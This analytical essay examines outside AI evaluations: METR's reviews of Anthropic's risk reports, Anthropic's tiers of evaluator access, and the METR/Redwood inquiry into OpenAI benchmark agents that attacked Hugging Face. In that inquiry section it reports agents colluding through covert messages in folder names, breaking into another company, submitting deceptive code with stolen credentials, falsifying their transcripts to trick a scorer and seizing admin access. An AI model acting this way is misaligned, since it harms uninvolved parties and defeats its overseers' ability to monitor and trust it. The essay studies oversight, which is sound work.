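### The survey of 16 employees

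In its wider risk report for February 2026, a separate document, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether, with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

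The report that METR reviewed in March had relied on the same survey, and METR treated this as a minor issue at the time. It noted that the five had given negative answers only after Anthropic contacted them, perhaps under some pressure, but accepted that all five had changed their minds. While METR was reviewing the section on automated research, Anthropic told it that one of the five had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR then called the reported result inaccurate and rated the problem as significant. It suggested writing that one participant had not answered directly and that the other 15 had put the chance below 50%.

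METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) came out in May, again in two versions. The updated version drops this criticism because METR expected Anthropic to correct its text. METR promised a further review if the published changes differed in a way that affected its opinions.

The correction would make the survey's results accurate but not very informative, because the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Somebody who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as somebody who thought it was zero. Employees also read at the start of the survey that Anthropic would use it to help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%.

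METR judges each major claim in three ways. It assesses adequacy of information by asking whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, or has left ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. It assesses analytical rigour by asking whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is overconfident. It then records whether it agrees with the claim, using evidence from the report or any other source.

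Anthropic's central claim was that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In its updated review, METR rates the information as sufficient, assuming that Anthropic corrects the survey result. It finds significant issues with rigour, partly because of the survey's design. But METR agrees with the claim, because its own tests suggested the model couldn't do such research and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field.

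Reporting only that METR agreed with the risk report's conclusion would be misleading. METR called the published evidence "inadequate" and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. Anthropic's private material helped but was not enough either. Some of the evidence that did persuade METR came from people using the model after its release, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on it when deciding to release the model.

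### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered several models, including Mythos 5 and one identified only as "Model 2". Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which had been METR's main complaint in March. METR may have influenced this, though many others had the same concern.

METR reviewed two sections. For the misalignment section, published on 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". METR had just received employee-level access, but these reviewers had started under older terms. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all of its conclusions. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed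 that the risk was low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data from METR's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR's summary of these terms doesn't mention a veto.

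This time METR disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic plans to have much stronger protection against theft, and monitoring of everything in its AI development, by the time it reaches that threshold. In August, Anthropic wrote that it didn't believe its models had reached it. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR also found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

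Readers can't check much of this because, as Rodriguez explains, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. McCandlish added that Anthropic's own forthcoming analysis would cover where the company stood in relation to its safety policy, as well as new steps on safety and security.

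McCandlish's argument about the roadmap is reasonable, but it probably means that readers will see the least of Anthropic's evidence when they most need it. In 2025, when the models were weak, Anthropic could publish nearly all of its case. The evidence becomes more sensitive as its models get closer to a dangerous threshold.

### Judging a case and building one

In a review, the developer decides which question to answer and which evidence to present. For example, Anthropic's February argument was about whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research. METR objected that progress could become much faster without full automation, if AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans still chose the direction.

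METR could raise that objection in its spring review just by reading Anthropic's argument, but it couldn't say how much faster progress had become. Its own study in the autumn, which used benchmark scores for unreleased models, found that the pace had roughly doubled, even though AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This was evidence of the speedup that Anthropic had failed to rule out.

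A reviewer can also miss what the developer leaves out. METR did suggest additions, such as a condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. But a missing step in an argument is much easier to notice than a missing fact about a company's systems. The risk of missing such facts was especially high in the October review, because METR had only the report to work from.

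Reviews take less work than a full investigation, and they require the developer to commit to specific claims that an outsider can rate one by one. If METR had only run its own tests of Opus 4.6, it might not have learned that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response.

### What the series shows about independence

Anthropic kept working with METR after letting it publish serious criticism. METR's *Updates* page lists its three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring systems two weeks after the critical March review. The page also lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, four months after METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. By October, METR had more access than at any earlier point.

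This is only weak evidence that METR was independent. Anthropic might have invited METR back because it respected criticism, or because the criticism did it little harm. In all five reviews, METR endorsed the conclusion that Anthropic presumably cared about most, that the risk was low. METR has a "critical" rating for problems serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion, and it didn't use this rating in any of the first three reviews. METR may well have endorsed the conclusion because the risk really was low, and it gives decent reasons to think so. But nobody has seen how Anthropic would react if METR rejected that conclusion.

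If Anthropic had stopped working with METR, that wouldn't have proved much either, because METR might have been too busy or Anthropic might have wanted reviewers with other expertise. Anthropic's power to veto reviews makes the record even harder to interpret, since the published reviews are the ones it chose not to block. There is no sign, however, that it ever blocked one.

The November review came closest to a real test. METR suggested that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold without recognising it, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In response, McCandlish praised METR's work and said that it had "complete independence to form their own conclusions". But investors may not have minded hearing that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

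## The METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI asked METR to investigate harm that OpenAI's models had already done to another company, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic were about harm that a model might do.

The incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI agent to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, with some safeguards off so that it could measure their full abilities. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But they could all install software from a shared internal store called Artifactory, and they began leaving messages for each other in the names of its folders. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and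 Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. An unreleased research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, powered the rest.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI linked it to its own agents, and it announced this the next day.

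OpenAI was already using the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion. On 29 July it announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess how the models had behaved. Their work would inform OpenAI's technical report, and they would publish their terms, scope and findings. OpenAI arranged this assessment voluntarily. In *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (The Indian Express), Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained that even reporting such incidents is still voluntary.

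### From two days to six

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood employee on contract to METR. As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free access to the models of the company involved, OpenAI. The team used about $400,000 worth of this access to analyse OpenAI's records.

OpenAI set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and the answer was useful even though the question could have served as an excuse. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be broken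 into in the intended way, which gives an agent a strong reason to look for a way to cheat.

The team arrived on the evening of 29 July for a visit planned to last two days. It began with about 80 transcripts, which record what individual agents did and thought, and a partial copy of the message board. It asked for more and got about 200 further transcripts and a much fuller copy of the board, but the board copy came late on the final day. In its first draft, the team warned OpenAI that it couldn't draw confident conclusions.

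On 3 August the team sent OpenAI an optional request for broader data and offered to go ahead without it if the report could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take a lot longer, and invited the team back for 5 and 6 August.

The researchers had most of the messages, but only those transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much they were missing, they took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

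OpenAI then collected almost 1,200 transcripts using a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team returned on 15 and 16 August to study them, and this time it could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

Without the extra visits, the inquiry would have ended after two days and missed how hard the agents had worked to falsify their own transcripts. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered this only on its second-to-last day. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent at some point appeared to run one command while actually running another. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but they altered the same records the investigators were reading.

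The team had used the message board to measure what was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI confirmed a result that made its own first selection look poor. For this reason, future agreements could provide for two overlapping sets of records.

### An AI investigator that had taken part

Three people could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk told The Indian Express that the model was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

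For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, under an innocent-looking description. The AI's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team ordered a second review, another AI suggested that the first might have made the agent sound too bad, because other agents on the message board had approved the plan. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt later wrote that the AI's output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The team didn't catch Sol lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

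There was far too much to read for a few more days on site to have solved this, but a different model might have helped. A reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked whether the team could have used Claude or a model that anyone can download. OpenAI would have had an obvious reason not to send its secret logs to Anthropic, but a downloadable model could have run on OpenAI's own computers.

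### OpenAI's redactions and edits

The agreement let the team outline its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't public. OpenAI gave feedback on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August. The report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. The team did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and checking its claims was outside the scope.

Some redactions were trivial, such as part of an agent's name, but others mattered more. The team's private report quoted the models' written reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts in the public report, so the team paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the research model. It cited intellectual property as the reason for both.

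The investigation report states on its first page that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. This is better than METR's similar statement in the *Frontier Risk Report*, because readers can often see where something is missing and what kind of information it is. But the details of the model's training might have helped explain why it behaved so badly.

The edits are harder to judge. In response to OpenAI's feedback, the team made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone", but readers can't see what changed because the first-page statement covers only redactions. Readers also can't see what changed in METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit. Publishing two versions, as METR did with its March review, would have been difficult because the early drafts were full of confidential material, but a list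 of the main changes would have helped.

The investigators also admitted in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stood by their substantive claims. The motive is respectable, since the public would be worse off if a harsh report led every company to keep investigators out. But the worry could only push the report towards what companies would tolerate, and the investigators didn't identify the passages it affected.

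The report is hardly gentle, since it describes hundreds of agents knowingly attacking an innocent company, but Cotra's personal essay was much blunter. It said that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Such forecasts were outside the inquiry's scope, and OpenAI's terms evidently didn't stop an investigator from publishing one. The report didn't deter every developer from working with METR, which was investigating Anthropic's own incidents by the autumn, according to Tom's Guide. Nobody can tell whether the report's milder wording contributed to this.

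### How independent was it?

In the inquiry's favour, the researchers' persistence got them more data. They said they had too little, and OpenAI twice let them come back for more while it was still dealing with the incident. They also disclosed the limits of their work in unusual detail and improved the public's understanding of what had happened. OpenAI had first said that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, and broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it into accepting them. The check they were trying to get around didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives much the same explanation.

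Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI hadn't published the prompt it gave the agents. The outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, described the prompt's instructions, which OpenAI's technical report left out. The instructions told agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

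Critics thought OpenAI was getting credit for scrutiny it controlled. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but wrote that their work "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite them again. Another objected that the scope was too narrow, and this complaint seems stronger.

The investigation's scope excluded most of what OpenAI's staff had done. OpenAI reports that an internal team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using Artifactory in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. METR and Redwood could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned fixes. They also could not cover events after 13 July, although the agents went on to gain administrator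 access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers by 19 July.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, which are more embarrassing than much of what the outsiders found. But neither METR nor Redwood checked them. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that the only people known to have examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI's report had "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

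The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but almost none about how well OpenAI handled the incident. OpenAI was reasonably careful in describing the scope, calling the work an independent investigation of "model alignment issues" rather than of the whole incident.

### METR's July proposal

On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for how to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, METR said that companies should keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, and that independent researchers should lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. The table compares the proposal with what the team got.

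| What METR proposed | Did the team get it? |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, how they reasoned, and whether they colluded or hid their actions | Yes, mostly for 7–13 July |
| Establish which safeguards were active | Partly; it could not assess how well they worked |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | No |
| Find out whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern | No |
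| Trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and judge the planned fixes | No |
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol |
| See complete transcripts | Nearly, on the third visit |
| Interview staff | Yes, nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | No |
| Retrain models without parts of the data, for the most thorough inquiries | No |

The team therefore got most of the information it needed to describe the behaviour, but very little that would help explain it. OpenAI investigated the causes itself and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. It believes this behaviour developed from training agents to work in teams. This explanation is plausible, but METR wanted outsiders to be able to test such claims.

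The lack of access to the research model especially limited the investigation. With access, the team could have given the agents a solvable task, or clearer permission to give up, and seen whether they still attacked. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Securing the model was sensible, since it had just broken into another company. But OpenAI could probably have allowed a few supervised experiments on an isolated machine. If it considered even that too dangerous, a clear public statement saying so would have been informative.

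The Decoder's summary includes no conditions for publication, so the fairest standard is OpenAI's promise that the team would publish its terms, scope and findings. The team published all three, with redactions, less than a month after it first arrived.

METR had expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and had suggested that a narrower one could come first to give the public the basic facts. The six days at OpenAI make a decent first stage, but a second would still need to address the questions about training, safeguards and the company's response.

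## Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that he wanted AI companies to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. His essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three steps. Anthropic could take only one of them alone, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were for AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, which would require the American government to exempt them from competition law, and for democracies then to negotiate with authoritarian governments.

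Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered evaluators such as METR a desk in its offices, a badge, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA* adds that evaluators could review how Anthropic trains its models, check whether it keeps its safety commitments and document incidents. Amodei admitted that Anthropic had had incidents like OpenAI's, though less serious, and said they happened partly because it had not filtered out all of its broken training environments.

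Infobae objected that letting outsiders check what Anthropic does is not the same as slowing down. That's true, and Diario TI points out that the essay set no timetable, computing limit or common measure for a slowdown. But the offer to evaluators was much more specific than the rest of the essay, so it is possible to check whether Anthropic honoured it.

### The negotiations

OpenAI followed within days, saying that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have shifted.

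The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to competitors. One measure under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators. This would make leaks less likely, but an engineer would hardly tell an evaluator, in front of a colleague, that a safeguard doesn't work. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This seems reasonable for individuals and has little downside. If the companies had applied it to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

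Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions, but did not deny that it fit some of them. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the reviewers learned how its models work and both sides got used to working together.

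OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. OpenAI's 2025 contracts had required its written approval for publications, so either its position had changed or its statement left room for approval rights over parts of a report.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, and only one described the change at Anthropic. But Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, because a right to approve a new evaluator's report is editorial control. The terms Anthropic announced a week later are also consistent with the account that it had made concessions to some evaluators and not to others.

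Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that the companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. She said evaluators have privileged access, but "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

### What each level allows

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was developing three levels of access. The table draws on Reuters' reporting and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

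| Level | Evaluators named | What they can see | Do they need approval to publish? | What Anthropic can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio | What they need for a narrow investigation | Yes | Anthropic can withhold approval from the whole report |
| Second | None | More information than at the first level | No | Some information, but evaluators can challenge redactions in public |
| Third | METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can see | No | Narrowly defined categories, and METR can challenge redactions in public |

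Anthropic's levels set both how much an evaluator can see and how freely it can publish, though the two don't have to go together. The AL1 to AL3 scale of Charnock and colleagues leaves publication out, so an evaluator with very limited access could still be free to publish whatever it found, which Anthropic's system doesn't allow.

Evaluators at the first level have the least access to confidential material, yet they are the only ones who need permission to publish, so fear of leaks can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's stated reason is more about trust, and it is fair to worry that a newcomer won't know which details are sensitive. But Anthropic could deal with inexperience by marking the confidential passages in a draft and leaving the rest alone, which is more or less how its second level already works.

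A probation period would be easier to defend if evaluators knew what they had to do to complete it. For example, Anthropic could say that an evaluator moves up a level after completing one review without a leak. If promotion depends only on Anthropic's general impression, evaluators at the first level have a reason to please Anthropic.

### METR's terms

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. This encouragement may matter as much as the laptops, because METR may hear about problems it didn't know to ask about. The academics in the Facebook study could not count on Meta's researchers to volunteer anything.

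Accounts differ on what restrictions apply to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The fuller Reuters story reports that all three remain off limits to METR. Reuters' first version, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists them as grounds for redacting what METR publishes, and includes only "certain" details of architecture. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes them as both off limits and grounds for redaction.

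It matters which is right, because METR can still take into account information that it can see but not publish, and can warn readers that this information affects the conclusions. If METR can't see the information at all, it may never learn that it is relevant.

Excluding customer data is easy to accept, and the evaluators' open letter allowed for it. The exclusion for legally privileged material is more worrying, because a company that has its lawyers investigate an incident may be able to claim privilege over the results. The exclusion for architecture could also limit METR's technical work. AL3, the top of Charnock and colleagues' scale, requires white-box access, which is hard to give without revealing the architecture. So METR could have nearly the same access as an Anthropic risk assessor and still fall short of AL3.

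The publication terms are much better than those METR had accepted before. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only within narrow categories, and METR can publicly describe a redaction and say whether it was justified, without revealing the redacted material. By contrast, companies could remove any non-public information about themselves from the *Frontier Risk Report*.

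METR can dispute a redaction, but Anthropic still decides what stays out, so the right has no force beyond embarrassment. Still, a company preparing a doubtful redaction now has to consider how it will look if METR tells reporters that the reason was poor.

METR told Reuters that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The agreement provides for openness, but Reuters' account of it mentions no deadline for redactions. If there is none, Anthropic could delay an urgent finding for months without using a veto.

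### The assessment of AI research acceleration

On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The assessment came out of an earlier agreement, not employee-level access. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), so the work began a month before Amodei's essay. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the work was separate from the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan.

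Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review of the August risk report were much broader than the October terms seem to allow because the review fell under an earlier agreement. That agreement let Anthropic redact anything non-public, and METR's only recourse was to tell readers about the redactions. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

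Zvi quotes METR's list of what it had seen, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and records of which employees had contributed to which advances. METR also did about 15 interviews. Anthropic and METR agreed on the topics beforehand and left out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant data.

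The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring acceleration met METR frequently, collected data for it, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. This help was generous, and METR could hardly have understood the data without it. It also meant that METR relied on Anthropic's experts to interpret Anthropic's records, as the academics in the Facebook study had relied on Meta's experts.

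Access to unreleased models clearly changed the results. METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to compare models across many benchmarks. Including the newer internal models refutes the argument, which Zvi says could be made from public models alone, that Anthropic had made one jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these internal models as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. With the newer models included, METR estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

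In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered quickly and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't mean an equal gain for the whole company. For example, an employee who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

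METR listed reasons why its main estimate could be wrong in either direction. AECI measures tasks with checkable answers, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other tasks. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen very recently, and AECI had sometimes understated models' real-world effects. METR found that no bottleneck was likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

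METR was unusually frank about the redactions in its assessment. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation, reproduces METR's statement that the report does not achieve transparency about the evidence and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that the table and its other explanations covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

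The table is a clear improvement on the general assurance in the summary of the *Frontier Risk Report*, but it can't make up for the missing evidence. A trustworthy reader's summary is nearly as good as the evidence itself when the evidence points clearly in one direction. But informed people disagree about what the missing evidence means, so outsiders would have gained much more from seeing it themselves.

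It is hard to know how different the report would have been under the October terms. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic withheld exactly what was driving the speed-up, and little of that sounds like customer data or legal advice. Some of it might count as model architecture, since a better network design can make training more efficient, but employees' records of how they use AI would not. Anthropic would have had to either publish a lot more or have another category for withholding information. The press accounts give only examples of the categories, so there may already be one for research secrets. If there is, and Anthropic interprets it broadly, the new terms could produce a report much like the old one, though METR would now be able to object in public.

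### SecureBio at the first level

SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report before it took on the review of the weapons chapter in the August report. Anthropic still placed SecureBio at the first level, where it needs approval to publish, but said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

Under its rules, SecureBio controls the "analysis, interpretation, and writeup of evidence" in its public reports. Read literally, the rules would let SecureBio agree to get Anthropic's approval before publishing, because they don't commit it to publishing a report on everything it examines. If Anthropic can only accept or refuse a finished text, any report that appears will still be SecureBio's work.

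But the literal reading ignores the purpose of the rules. SecureBio does not let developers redact results to hide an unfavourable finding, and refusing to approve a report hides all of its findings. The need for approval can also affect the text without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose SecureBio writes that a safeguard is inadequate and Anthropic replies that it would be happy to approve the report if that paragraph were "more balanced". If SecureBio refused, Anthropic could leave the report unpublished. SecureBio would then have to choose between a softer paragraph and no report, and control of the write-up should protect it from that choice.

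The prospect of a higher level of access adds to the pressure on SecureBio, because Anthropic will decide whether the review went smoothly enough to earn it. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results, but has no equivalent rule about access.

Caution is easier to justify in biology than in most fields. But SecureBio already has a process for withholding dangerous details, and Anthropic could have asked for the power to remove dangerous passages without also taking the power to stop the report. Anthropic's decision is also hard to reconcile with what it had told Reuters, that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their conclusions and what to publish. SecureBio seems to be one of those evaluators because of its pilot review.

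The arrangement has one useful protection, which is that Anthropic announced the review publicly, so people will notice if no report appears. Its absence would still be ambiguous, since SecureBio might be late or might have found nothing useful to say. SecureBio could reduce this ambiguity by agreeing on a publication date with Anthropic and announcing it. In the finished report, it could also disclose that Anthropic had the right to refuse publication and what changes Anthropic requested.

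The terms will matter more if reviews like this become routine. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, criticised Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of its non-public evidence on chemical and biological risks. This was a serious gap because Anthropic's case relied largely on subjective evidence. The critique called for assessments modelled on SecureBio's earlier work for all major releases, with assessors given access to all the data behind Anthropic's decision and answers to follow-up questions. If Anthropic agreed to that but kept its power of approval, it could publish a favourable review on the day of a release and delay an unfavourable one until people had lost interest.

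### Faculty and Accenture's other business

When Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September, it said the two were still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report their findings. By mid-October METR had employee-level access, while Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage. Its planned work with Faculty includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and checks on whether models behave as intended.

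Anthropic will pay for this work, which the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter allows as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. Anthropic's own standard, as Punto Informatico describes it, is stricter: evaluators should neither own shares in the developer nor receive funding from it. If that description is accurate, Faculty, Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, would not meet the standard. The description may be a loose summary, because a ban on all payment would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's announced plan to pay Faculty.

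The letter's condition against other significant business is a much bigger problem, because Faculty's owner, Accenture, has a joint business group with Anthropic. Accenture could say that Faculty is a specialist unit with its own managers, or that a company of Accenture's size earns too little from Anthropic for the business to be "significant". The argument about size is weaker than it looks, because a partnership with a leading AI developer can bring a consulting firm many other clients. Accenture may therefore care about the partnership far more than the present revenue suggests.

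Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are "only useful if people can trust what they report". Warner is probably sincere, and Faculty's testers may do excellent work, but the conflict of interest exists even if everyone is honest. A critical report from Faculty could cause trouble for colleagues elsewhere in Accenture who sell services together with Anthropic, and everyone involved would know this before testing began.

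Based on what is publicly known, Accenture does not meet the open letter's conditions. It could reduce the problem by publishing the fee and the size of its other business with Anthropic, keeping Faculty's evaluators out of sales work, and promising that their pay and promotion won't depend on the relationship. Faculty would also need the right to publish without approval, as METR has. Without that right, Faculty is more accurately described as a contractor that helps Anthropic test its models. That is respectable work, and most industries rely on firms that do it, but the public shouldn't treat the results as independent oversight.

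Hugging Face, which was in talks with Anthropic in October, would have a different conflict of interest. It knows better than most what rogue agents can do, because it has been the victim of several hundred of them. But it also hosts models that compete with Claude, so its commercial interest could push it towards a harsh report. As with a friendly evaluator, the remedy is to disclose the interest and let readers see as much of the evidence as possible.

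### Six people and the bank-examiner comparison

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees, and Anthropic repeated the comparison when it announced METR's access. The comparison fits the practical arrangement well, because an examiner who spends months in a bank learns which managers avoid questions and which reports go unread, and METR's staff can learn similar things at Anthropic.

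Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison with bank supervision works against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. METR's six would have to review the risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results available to an employee while also designing their own evaluations. Krell has seen two auditors in a large security audit find real problems in the areas they had time to reach, and calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

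The objection is right about coverage. If METR reports that it found no serious flaws, it matters a great deal that only six people were looking, because readers need to know how much of the company they examined. The size of the team matters much less if METR reports a flaw. METR could help by listing the systems it didn't examine.

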